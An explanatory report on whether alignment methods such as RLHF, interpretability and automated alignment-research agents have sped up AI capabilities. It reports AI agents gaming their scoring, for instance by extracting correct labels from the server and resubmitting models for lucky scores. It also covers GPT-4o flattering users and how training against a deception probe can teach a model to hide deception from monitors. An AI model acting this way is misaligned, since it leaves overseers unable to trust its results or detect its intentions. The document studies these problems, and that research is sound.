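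Process supervision means scoring each step of a model's reasoning instead of only the final answer. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human labels on individual steps in solutions to mathematics problems. They had a language model write many solutions to each problem and used a reward model to choose one. A reward model trained on the step labels chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for one trained only on final answers.

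Lightman and colleagues argued that process supervision is safer because it rewards reasoning that people have approved, whereas a model scored only on its answers can reach the right one by bad reasoning. They described the result as a negative alignment tax and hoped the capability gain would lead more developers to adopt the method, which would spread its safety benefit. Process supervision also has roots in ordinary work on mathematical reasoning, so it is only partly an alignment method.

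Reinforcement learning on checkable answers originated mostly outside research on human feedback. A program checks whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct or whether code passes its tests, and the reward is, for example, 1 for success and 0 for failure. This is close to training on a game score, which researchers were doing before 2017. Christiano and colleagues compared their own method with that kind of training.

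Still, the training method is much the same. In the objective above, a developer can replace the reward model's score r(x, y) with the result of the check and keep the rest. OpenAI's alignment researchers had been among the first to build software for this kind of training on large language models, and a company with a working RLHF system already had much of what it needed. Alignment researchers had themselves taken PPO from general research on reinforcement learning.

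In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek described a version of its R1 model trained on problems with checkable answers, using simple rules to reward correctness and format, and no example answers. The model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models at this stage because a language model can exploit their errors in long training runs. It also reported trying step-by-step reward models without success. At least in this case, the largest gain didn't depend on the learned reward or the human judgements, the parts of RLHF to which alignment researchers had contributed most.

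In 2025 and 2026, RLHF is one of several parts of post-training. DeepSeek trained the final version of R1 with checkable rewards for mathematics and code, and with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. For its V3.2 model, from late 2025, it combined training on reasoning, agent tasks and alignment with human preferences in a single stage, using an AI judge and written criteria for tasks that a simple rule can't score. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses Claude to rank possible responses by how well they follow it. The leading American companies publish little about how much they use each method. Preferences from people or AI judges nevertheless remain important where no program can check the answer, such as in tone, advice and refusals.

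### How much RLHF sped up AI

Christiano (2023) defended his work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. He had seen RLHF as a basic solution that researchers needed before they could work on harder ones, such as debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge. In 2017 many researchers thought that training on costly human judgements was impractical, and he wanted to show otherwise. He also argued that researchers can learn more about the failures of RLHF by building it than by predicting them.

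He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI did very little harm, speeding up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020 and perhaps bringing powerful AI forward by a few days. He thought that imitating good answers works nearly as well as RLHF, and that the more commercially valuable RLHF became, the more certain it was that somebody else would have developed it. He also argued that making models less useful would only hide their abilities for a while, and that investment would rise more abruptly once people noticed them.

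Critics pointed to ChatGPT, which set off a contest between Google and Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor. One critic estimated that it led to around $10 billion of additional investment in AI, and he attributed most of that to RLHF. He argued that Anthropic, whose founders came largely from OpenAI, was the only other capability-focused company to build its own RLHF system between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT. DeepMind published Sparrow two months before ChatGPT, but this hardly counts as an independent discovery either, because DeepMind had helped to develop RLHF in 2017 and a researcher who had led OpenAI's work on it for language models had since moved there.

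The disagreement shrank somewhat when the two sides put numbers on it. Christiano thought human-level AI would arrive one to four weeks later without the release of ChatGPT, while the critic guessed closer to eight to sixteen weeks. Both were rough guesses about the effect of ChatGPT as a whole, and RLHF can account for only part of that effect. Christiano gave more weight to the free and simple chat interface.

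The main question is how soon developers would have found another way to make language models usable. InstructGPT offers some evidence. Its contractors preferred the full RLHF model to a supervised model of the same size about 73% of the time. That is a substantial advantage, but the supervised model was itself much better than GPT-3. For much of 2022, OpenAI sold text-davinci-002, a model trained without reinforcement learning to imitate good answers, including outputs that people had rated highly. Christiano saw only a modest difference between it and its RLHF-trained successor, released just before ChatGPT.

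Other companies were also making progress without RLHF. In 2021, Google published a way to train models on academic tasks written as instructions, and by early 2022 it had a conversational model, LaMDA, trained without RLHF. OpenAI's contractors preferred InstructGPT to a version of GPT-3 trained on Google's instruction data 78% of the time. However, Ouyang and colleagues blamed this mainly on the data, which contained too few of the open-ended requests that customers make. A competitor could have fixed that by paying for better examples.

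The critics' argument about reliability is stronger. A company may care more about a bad answer that ends up in the newspapers than about the average answer, and RLHF may be especially good at preventing bad answers. Microsoft's Bing chatbot insulted and threatened some users after its launch in February 2023. Outside observers guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and one critic took the chatbot's behavior as a sign that supervised training wasn't good enough for a product. Christiano thought Microsoft had simply done the supervised training badly. The example can't settle the question because it rests on a guess about one company's methods.

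RLHF probably brought a mass-market chatbot forward by months rather than years. Supervised models were already close, several companies had the means to improve them, and ChatGPT's timing also depended on OpenAI's decision to release it. A delay of months in one product would have delayed AI as a whole by less, because much of the investment would have come anyway. The 2023 estimates came before reinforcement learning on checkable answers became important, so they don't count any time developers saved there by reusing RLHF software. DeepSeek's success with simple rules suggests this saving was also limited.

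### Intended use and the influence of competition

The people who developed RLHF made clear before ChatGPT that they wanted companies to use the method, so its use in ChatGPT wasn't diversion. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback*, on the 2017 results, called for open research so that companies would adopt the best practices "as widely as possible". Christiano and colleagues wanted practical applications, and Ouyang and colleagues set out to lower the alignment tax so that developers would have no reason to prefer unaligned models. A helpful, commercially successful assistant was one of the outcomes these researchers wanted.

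*Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* argues that RLHF has undergone "capabilities capture". Christiano had wanted it to be a first step towards methods that would still work when people can no longer judge a model's answers. Companies adopted RLHF because it was profitable, but had much less commercial reason to develop those later methods. This is a fair criticism of how the industry has spent its effort, though no company had promised to use RLHF only for safety.

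Competition had little to do with the invention of RLHF. Although OpenAI and DeepMind were already rivals in 2017, they developed it together and published it. After ChatGPT, competition helped make RLHF standard within months. It also affects what companies reward. *A Brief Explainer on the Simplest Form of AI Alignment* (2025) points out that developers use RLHF both to make outputs safe and to match what people like in tasks such as planning and research. A company competing for users has a reason to favour what people like.

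OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025 when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Among other changes, the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training. The new version flattered users and agreed with them so readily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Some of the company's testers had felt before the launch that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a trial had liked it.

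## Interpretability research

OpenAI discovered from GPT-4o's responses that the model had begun to flatter users. Interpretability researchers look for the causes of such behaviour by studying what happens inside a model when it produces an output. Many of them do this for safety, because a model can behave well in tests for the wrong reasons. But an engineer who understands how a model works may also see how to build a better one. After two groups of academics said interpretability research had helped them design faster language models, some people in AI safety began to ask whether researchers should publish such work at all.

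### What the tools find

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most leading models use the Transformer design, in which units called attention heads compare each token with earlier ones and copy information from those that match.

Induction heads are attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Suppose a news story introduces a "Judge Okafor", and the word "Judge" appears again ten paragraphs later. A head in an earlier layer has labelled each token with the token before it, so "Okafor" carries the label "Judge". An induction head in a later layer finds the token with that label and makes "Okafor" the likely next word. This works even for names that never appeared in training. Researchers at Anthropic described the mechanism in 2021 and 2022, and argued that it explains most of a Transformer's ability to pick up a task from examples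 in the prompt.

Other tools split a model's activity into readable parts. At each token, the model's internal state is a long list of numbers, its activations, and a single number rarely means anything by itself. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this list as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. In the simplest version, it turns the activations x into feature strengths f and then tries to rebuild x from them:

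f = ReLU(Wx + b),  x̂ = Df + c

Training sets the values of W, b, D and c, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes using many features at once. Researchers then read the passages where a feature is strongest and name it. For example, Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, reports in *Under the hood of a reasoning model* that it found features in DeepSeek's R1 for backtracking, where the model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another.

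Researchers can also make a behaviour more common by adding a feature to the activations, which they call steering. However, *Control Reinforcement Learning* points out that you can't tell whether amplifying a feature will change the output just from knowing that it is active. A probe needs fewer resources. It is a simple classifier trained to recognise one thing in the activations, such as a false claim.

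### From induction heads to new architectures

Attention is expensive. Because it compares every token with every earlier one, doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. State-space models avoid this by reading the text in order and keeping a summary of fixed size, the state x:

xᵢ = Axᵢ₋₁ + Buᵢ,  yᵢ = Cxᵢ + Duᵢ

Here uᵢ is the input at token i, yᵢ is the output, and A, B, C and D are matrices. In 2022 these models took little compute to run on long texts but predicted language less well than Transformers.

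Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used two small artificial tasks to find out why. In the induction task, a model reads a string of letters containing a special marker. When the marker reappears at the end, the model has to recall which letter followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then sees "a" and has to answer "2". Existing state-space models did badly, which suggested that they couldn't remember what came after a particular event or compare tokens in different places.

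Fu and colleagues designed a layer, H3, to do both. One state-space model inside it shifts its memory by one place at each step, from [a, b, c] to [0, a, b], so that it holds the most recent tokens. Another can hold information for the rest of the text. H3 multiplies their outputs by other signals from the input, so that it passes on a stored value only when the tokens match.

| Model | Induction task | Associative recall | Perplexity on ordinary text |
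|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (older state-space model) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces (older state-space model) | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | – | – | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | – | – | 19.6 |

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. These models had about 125 million parameters, which is very small by current standards.

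H3 alone performed nearly as well as the Transformer, and the hybrid with two attention layers beat it by one point. A hybrid that combined the older Gated State Spaces layer with two attention layers beat the Transformer by 0.8 points, so using H3 instead of the older layer added only 0.2 points. Larger H3 hybrids, up to 2.7 billion parameters, also did slightly better than Transformers of the same size and generated text up to 2.4 times as fast. The speed comes from the state-space design and better code, neither of which derives from induction heads.

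Fu and colleagues took one of their two test tasks from interpretability research, which also gave them a reason to think both tasks mattered. They credit the other task, associative recall, to a 2016 paper on memory in neural networks, and the multiplications in their architecture to linear attention, an earlier attempt to reduce the computation that attention requires. If Anthropic's researchers had kept their work private, an academic group could still have found the same weakness using associative recall, though the failures on that task were less dramatic.

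Interpretability had a larger part in Hyena, a successor to H3 that Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, including several of the H3 researchers, presented in *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023). They compared designs on tasks "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability", the branch that tries to reverse-engineer a model's computations, and made these tasks harder by using larger vocabularies and much longer sequences. Hyena alternates long convolutions, which mix information across the whole text, with multiplications like H3's. At 335 million parameters, it matched a Transformer's perplexity with 20% less computation. It was twice as fast as highly optimised attention on texts of about 8,000 tokens, and 100 times as fast at 64,000. Poli and colleagues tested no language model above a billion parameters, so the 20% saving may not hold for larger ones.

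No frontier model seems to have used either architecture in its original form. In a comment on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a post about H3, the alignment researcher Lawrence Chan wrote that he knew of no advance credited to interpretability by its authors that had contributed to state-of-the-art models. He thinks almost every attempt to build extra structure into neural networks does worse than simpler methods with more computing power.

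His comment is a few years old, and H3 now has successors. Dao later co-developed Mamba, a state-space architecture from late 2023 that builds on H3's design, and Nvidia and IBM have released models that combine Mamba layers with a few attention layers. These models are used in practice, but their developers changed much more than the part that interpretability inspired. The leading American companies don't publish their architectures, so outsiders can't rule out that they use something similar.

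The answer also depends on what counts as interpretability. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Chris Potts of Stanford argues that studies of attention have led to many fundamental improvements. He cites research on attention sinks, tokens that attract a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. He admits that much of this research is informal analysis, unlike the structured methods most people associate with the field. If such analysis counts, interpretability has clearly made models more capable, but engineers who study attention to improve a model aren't diverting an alignment tool.

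### Features as a training signal

The architecture papers used interpretability as a source of ideas. In 2025 and 2026 researchers have also built the tools into training itself.

*Resa* (2025) openly uses sparse autoencoders, an interpretability tool, to improve capabilities. It trains an autoencoder on one small reasoning model, inserts the frozen autoencoder into a second model, and fine-tunes that model on questions with verified answers. This is meant to transfer reasoning features from the first model to the second. Because some model must already have the ability, the method is better suited to spreading capabilities cheaply than to advancing the frontier.

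*Features as Rewards*, by Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire (2026), addresses hallucinations, the false claims that models present as fact. A program can check a sum, but checking a biography takes a person or a large model with web search, which is too slow and expensive for reinforcement learning. Prasad and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro check claims written by a much smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, and trained probes on Gemma's activations to predict the results. One probe finds factual claims in the text, and another flags those that are probably false. Gemma then keeps, retracts or corrects each flagged claim. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections, and these scores form part of the reward in reinforcement learning.

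The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but this includes running the probes while Gemma writes and choosing the best of 32 attempts at each correction. The trained model on its own hallucinated 10% less. Another 35 points came from inserting corrections into the text as Gemma wrote, which kept it from building on its errors, and 13 points came from the corrections themselves. With the same probes but without the training, Gemma hallucinated about 31% less.

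Capability hardly changed on standard tests. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2, and the score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 72.3 to 73.0. The method's low cost matters more for capability work. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818, compared with an estimated $344,064 if Gemini had judged every correction. Prasad and colleagues present their method as a way to extend reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks in general. A developer could train a probe in the same way to recognise a sound argument or a promising research plan.

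Such a probe may not work. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) sorted a model's reasoning into attempts with high and low rewards and looked for features that distinguished them. The features they found mostly tracked whether a solution was complete rather than whether the reasoning was good. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, presented at a 2026 conference, reports a similar failure in robotics. Its method could pick robot actions with much higher feature scores than randomly chosen ones, but the robots didn't succeed more often.

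### Finding out what data will teach

Interpretability can also help a developer choose what a model learns. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler et al., 2026) describes running human preference data through a model before training on it, and recording which features differ between the preferred and rejected answers. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that these differences predict what the model will learn with an R² of 0.9, meaning they account for 90% of the variation in the measured changes.

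Goodfire tested the method mainly on a public dataset of about 260,000 pairs of answers, which the research institute Ai2 uses for its Olmo models. Ordinary training on this data raised general performance but also made models more willing to help with harmful requests presented as fiction. In many pairs, the preferred answer played along with the story and the rejected one refused. After Goodfire adjusted the data or the training, performance rose by a similar amount without the loss of safety. Two other problems, invented web links and flattery about nonsensical physics, were harder to remove. *From Data to Behavior* describes a related method developed outside Goodfire.

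One way to adjust the training is to change the reward:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ s(x, y)

Here r is the original reward for answer y to prompt x, s measures how strongly the answer expresses an unwanted concept, and λ is the strength of the correction. Suppose a flattering answer has a reward of 2.0 and a plain one has 1.6. If s is 1 for the flattering answer and 0 for the plain one, and λ is 0.5, the flattering answer's reward falls to 1.5, below the plain one's. To test this, Bhalla and colleagues changed the answers to 5% of the prompts in the training data to teach a model odd traits, including a habit of bringing up goblins. Changing the reward greatly reduced these traits, as did steering the model during training.

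Bhalla and colleagues note that reversing the sign of the correction strengthens a concept rather than suppressing it. A company that uses the formula to discourage flattery could also use it to encourage careful planning, if it had a feature that accurately measured such planning.

Goodfire openly intends its interpretability tools to serve both alignment and capability work. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, its chief scientist, Thomas McGrath, promises both better alignment and learning from fewer examples. He gives the example of a text that solves mathematics problems in pirate language. Ordinary training teaches a model both the mathematics and the pirate talk, while the methods he proposes would let a developer keep only the mathematics. He expects these methods to make dramatically better use of computing power. He also writes that Goodfire isn't trying to build superintelligence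 through recursive self-improvement. But the company is building the methods into Silico, a platform for developers, and its customers may have other aims. A customer who uses the tools to make a model learn faster is using them as Goodfire intends.

### The risk of spoiling a monitor

*Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* raises an objection known in AI safety as "the most forbidden technique". Suppose a developer penalizes a model whenever a probe detects that it is planning to deceive its user. The model can avoid the penalty either by giving up deception or by representing its plans in a form the probe doesn't recognize. If it learns the second, the developer still has a deceptive model, but the probe no longer detects the deception.

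McGrath agrees that naive versions fail this way. To prevent this, Goodfire runs the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. The copy reads the trained model's text, and the probes score the copy's activations. The trained model's own activations don't affect the reward, so disguising them would not increase it. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's summary of the hallucination experiment, reports that changing the behaviour was far easier than changing the internal representations. The reward probes worked about as well on the trained model as on the copy, and the monitoring probes still caught 56% of the trained model's hallucinations.

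This is encouraging, but hallucination is an easy case. A model that gets a date wrong isn't trying to conceal it, and Prasad and colleagues never used the two monitoring probes directly as a reward. The frozen copy also doesn't stop a model from learning to write text that fools the copy. A developer would need an independent check to catch that, like the one Gemini provided in the experiment, and such a check may not exist for skilful deception.

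McGrath also suggests using some interpretability tools for training and reserving others for the final test. He concedes that this is still hypothetical, and that the tools may share assumptions and so fail together. The plan also requires a company to keep its reserved tools out of training. In a close race the company would be tempted to train with them, since a better product brings in revenue at once, while the damage to a safety test might not show until much later.

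### The debate over publishing

In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan argue that no general rule about publishing will do, and that researchers should weigh how much a finding helps alignment against how much it could help capability work. Chan later recalled that worry about H3 was one of the reasons they wrote it.

Replies to *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* disagreed about the implications. One argues that researchers should hold back results they strongly suspect would improve capabilities, but that this applies to any research and interpretability deserves no special caution. Another commenter thinks that improving models is easier than understanding them, and that far more people have an incentive to do it. If so, even a finding equally useful for both purposes would mostly be used for capability work.

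*A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, an essay from October 2024, gives a more suspicious view of the companies. At its peak the space race took 4.4% of the American federal budget, and landing a rocket at a chosen spot on the moon requires much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. The essay suggests that interpretability similarly has a second use for AI companies, because they can use it to find where their models are inefficient. Commercial incentives would then steer idealistic researchers towards safety work that companies can reuse.

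A reply to *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* objects that nobody had yet used interpretability to achieve a major capability gain that wouldn't have happened anyway. It adds that until a method produces such gains, a company's choice of research depends heavily on chance, such as its leaders' tastes and which good researchers are available. The essay describes a plausible motive but cites no budgets or internal decisions showing that companies acted on it. Its case has become somewhat stronger since 2024, because Goodfire now sells interpretability to developers as a way to build better models.

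The published measurements still support the sceptics' view. Hyena's 20% saving is the largest gain in general capability clearly linked to interpretability, but it was measured on a small model, and the design also drew on several other sources. Goodfire's hallucination work barely changed general test scores, and its data method preserved a performance gain that ordinary training already provided. Most of the results for the newer methods come from Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in them, and from models far behind the frontier. But the leading companies may have gained more from their own interpretability teams without disclosing it.

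On this evidence, Hobbhahn and Chan's test favours publishing most findings about how existing models work. A method that uses features as a reward that takes little compute is a harder case, because it could matter a great deal if it works for reasoning. But withholding a paper on the method would achieve little if its developers sold the method as a product.

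## Automated alignment researchers

When a developer uses interpretability to improve a model, an engineer still has to choose the probe, design the reward and run the training. In 2026 researchers working with Anthropic tested whether AI agents could do this kind of research themselves. The agents, called automated alignment researchers, propose a method, train a model with it, check the score and try again, for hours or days, without a person directing each step. An agent that can raise a safety score this way can presumably raise a capability score too, so these agents may be the easiest alignment tool to divert to capability work.

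### A weak teacher and a strong student

People will have trouble supervising an AI system that is more capable than they are, because they won't reliably know which of its answers are good. Researchers study this problem through weak-to-strong supervision, which OpenAI introduced in 2023. A small model stands in for the human and labels examples, getting some of them wrong. A larger model then trains on those labels. The larger model has already learned a good deal in its first training run, so it may learn the intended task without copying all of the small model's mistakes.

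The usual measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here "teacher" is the small model's accuracy, "student" is the large model's accuracy after training on the small model's labels, and "ceiling" is the large model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher is 60%, the ceiling is 80%, and the student is 65%, training has recovered 5 of the 20 points, so the PGR is 0.25. A PGR of 0 means the large model is no more accurate than the small one, and 1 means it is as accurate as it would be after training on correct labels.

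In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher was an open model with half a billion parameters, and the student, Qwen3-4B-Base, had four billion. In the main task, the models predicted which of two chat answers people prefer, as a reward model does in RLHF.

Each agent worked in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment, but could read the other agents' findings on a shared forum and copy their code. To test an idea, it sent predictions to a server that held the correct labels and returned a PGR. The researchers gave each agent a vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress.

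Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best result was a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. In the example above, these scores would correspond to student accuracies of 64.6% and 79.4%. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. One of their simpler methods scored 0.75 by training the student only on the half of the examples whose labels best fit its existing internal representations of them.

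This comparison favours the agents. They had the researchers' code to start from, and if the two researchers worked eight-hour days, the agents put in about seven times as many hours. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked, which let them tune their methods to the test.

Wen and colleagues therefore tested two of the methods on judging whether solutions to mathematics and programming problems are correct, tasks the agents hadn't used to develop them. According to *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the experiment, the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, the latter about twice the human result. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse.

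The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the programs against tests they had written themselves. Some tried many random starting points and kept the luckiest result. Others extracted correct labels from the server by changing a single prediction and checking whether the PGR rose. The researchers patched the environment, but the agents found new tricks. A cap on submissions helped only when it was extremely tight, around ten over hundreds of hours. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the hacked entries.

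In a trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, the researchers tested a method that estimates how often the teacher is wrong about different kinds of examples and corrects the labels accordingly. It improved the score by half a point, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that the signal they got from the base model was too weak, because they tried only one simple way of eliciting its preferences. Anthropic describes the method as the agents' most effective, but the version Wen and colleagues describe had a PGR of 0.78, so the 0.97 method may never have been tried in production.

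Wen and colleagues published the code for the agents' environment, along with the datasets and the human baselines. Anyone with access to a capable model and a few GPUs can run the experiment or adapt it.

### Ten alignment failures

The second experiment, from August 2026, dealt with faults that real models have. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) covers ten faults that have public tests, including deception, flattery, false claims and obeying malicious instructions hidden in a document. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, training small open models with two to seven billion parameters.

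Four other agents first surveyed the published research. In each round, an agent read the survey and the results so far, chose a method, and described it in a short paper before seeing its results. A monitoring model checked the code and rejected any method that used test data or training examples from a stronger model. If the method passed, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result to a leaderboard.

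A method's score on each test was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. For example, a method that raised a model's honest answers from 60% to 80% closed half the gap to 100%, so it scored 0.5. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores across three to five tests. If a method scores 0.5, 0.5 and 0.04 on three tests, the ordinary average is 0.35 but the geometric mean is 0.22. If one test doesn't improve at all, the geometric mean is zero. This pushed the agents towards changing the behaviour itself instead of learning one test.

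The leading method beat the untrained model on all ten faults, in a test that the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further trials also worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of the original. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, but none of the 39 became a reported result. The cheating was mostly agents resubmitting the same model to try for a higher score by chance.

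#### The capability check

A model can become safer by becoming useless, for instance by refusing every request. To prevent this, the scoring program also gave each model 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 school mathematics problems and 200 prompts with precise instructions. It rejected a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of these three sets lay entirely below the original model's.

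With so few questions, the intervals are wide. If the original model follows all the instructions in 60% of the prompts, its interval runs from about 53% to 67%. A trained model that scores 49% would have an interval of about 42% to 56%, which overlaps with the original's, so it would pass despite losing 11 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that capability is unchanged. Instruction-following fell for the reported methods on all ten faults, which is hard to attribute to chance, and it fell by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them.

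Many of these methods therefore seem to carry an alignment tax. A company looking for capability gains would have little use for them in their current form, though it might still use the agents that found them.

#### People and agents

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, each with at least a year in technical AI safety and a paper on one of the faults. The ideas covered seven faults. On each of the seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, taking an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

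But the researchers had up to eight hours to write a proposal and never saw how it performed, while the agents could revise theirs after every score. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts, which inflates it by chance. Chen and colleagues see the result as evidence that agents can supply promising methods in quantities that people can't, rather than as a direct contest. They paid the researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour to run.

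Their last trial comes closest to what a company might do in practice. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could only create training data, not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions. The best used only about 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65% on an automated audit of all ten faults. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

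The result is less impressive than it looks, partly because the early version had already had some alignment-related training. Sonnet 5 was also trying to raise the score on this same audit, whereas the main experiments used a similar audit as the independent test.

### The same loop with a capability score

Neither Anthropic study reports that anyone used these agents for capability work. The following description of what a developer would have to change to use them this way is an inference from the published designs.

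The August system's scoring program already tests every trained model on 200 mathematics problems to check for side effects. If the owner wants a model that is better at school mathematics, they can make the score on those problems the target, and either use the safety tests to check for side effects or drop them.

| Part of the system | Alignment version | Capability version |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the agents | Describe a fault such as deception and name its tests | Describe a skill such as mathematics and name its tests |
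| Survey of published research | Covers methods for reducing the fault | Covers methods for teaching the skill |
| Agents, sandboxes, forum and leaderboard | As described above | Unchanged |
| Proposal, code check and training run | No examples from stronger models | Unchanged, except that the owner might allow such examples |
| Score to raise | Share of the safety gap closed | Share of the mathematics gap closed |
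| Check for side effects | Reject if capability collapses | Reject if safety collapses, or no check |

The owner would need a larger set of problems, since 200 are too few to detect small gains, and probably longer training runs. The agents would also have to start their search over, because a training method that reduces flattery doesn't teach a model algebra. But the parts that took the most engineering would stay the same, and an outsider monitoring the computers would see the same agents writing the same kind of code.

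The April experiment is closer still to capability work, because it tested the agents' methods on checking mathematics and checking code. A developer that trains a model to solve problems needs a way to judge its solutions. If a program can do this, the developer doesn't need weak-to-strong methods. They could help with long proofs, or with software whose quality depends on more than passing tests, because correct labels are scarce there and the developer may have only an unreliable judge. Methods that train a strong model well from poor labels are useful both for supervision and for building a better product. The failed trial on Sonnet 4 suggests that the April methods aren't yet good enough for either.

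Some of the agents' tricks would not be cheating in capability work. When an agent ran programs against tests to find out which were correct, it defeated the purpose of an experiment on learning from a weak teacher, but running tests is a standard way to calculate rewards in capability training. Another trick, taking the most common of many answers, is a well-known way to make a model more accurate at mathematics.

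### Agents that raise capability scores

Other researchers have already run agents of this kind on capability tests. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) gave commercial coding agents a base model, a target test, one GPU and ten hours. The agents could search the web, choose their data and use any training method, but the rules forbade them to train on the test questions, alter the scoring or submit a different model. The benchmark combines four small base models with seven tests covering mathematics, science, programming, health advice, creative writing and the use of software tools.

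Results have improved quickly. The figures for Opus 5 and later systems come from *Import AI 468*, a newsletter by Clark, one of Anthropic's founders.

| Model or agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Base models without training | 7.5% |
| Agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 9.9% |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 17.1% |
| Base models with a few examples in the prompt | 18.1% |
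| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% |
| Agent with Claude Opus 5 | 34.1% |
| Agent with Claude Fable 5 | 41.8% |
| Locus, a research system built on Claude Opus 5 | 44.7% |
| The developers' own trained versions | 51.1% |

The early gains are less impressive than they seem, because a base model often fails by giving its answer in the wrong format, and a few examples in the prompt fix much of that without any training. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% mainly by teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers. More recent systems have passed that level.

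The agents could already beat the professionals on narrow targets. One trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a test of calling software tools, compared with 67% for Google's own version. But the agent was optimizing for that one test, while Google was building a general assistant. *MMPostTrainBench* (2026), which extends the idea to models that handle images as well as text, also measures how training affects performance outside the target, much as Chen and colleagues did with their capability check.

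Intology, the start-up behind Locus, built PostTrainBench+, a variant of PostTrainBench that lifts the limit of ten hours on one GPU. Using more than 4,000 GPU-hours, Locus scored 51.6%, and its models together beat the official version of the smallest base model, Qwen3-1.7B. The standard rules would allow at most 70 GPU-hours for seven runs on that model. The result also again compares specialised models with a single general one.

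Two papers also have a fairly direct link to Anthropic's experiments. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives results for Qwen3-4B-Base, the student in the April study. An agent with Opus 4.8, the model behind the August agents, raised the average capability score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 4.5% to 30.8%. An agent with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised it to 36.5%, and the official version scores 44.8%. In *Athanor* (2026), which is closer to Anthropic's design, a team of four agents running Claude Opus 5.5 spent 104 hours training the same base model in mathematics, logic, code, knowledge, following instructions and multi-step tasks. Each agent had eight GPUs, and a second set of tasks measured the same skills on different material.

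So changing the score does seem to be enough, at least for small models. But these projects also weaken the case that Anthropic's agents sped up capability work, because capability teams didn't have to wait for alignment researchers to write such a loop. PostTrainBench appeared in March 2026, a month before Anthropic published its code, and it needed little more than a prompt, a scoring file and an agent that anyone could rent. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that other groups have since built to raise PostTrainBench scores, and creates practice tasks for training agents in post-training.

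PostTrainBench may be the better example of diversion. Rank and colleagues hoped it would help people track the automation of AI research and study the risks. Within months, developers were using it as a target. Still, anyone who publishes a leaderboard can expect people to compete on it, and the paper doesn't limit the benchmark's purpose to safety.

#### Cheating on capability tests

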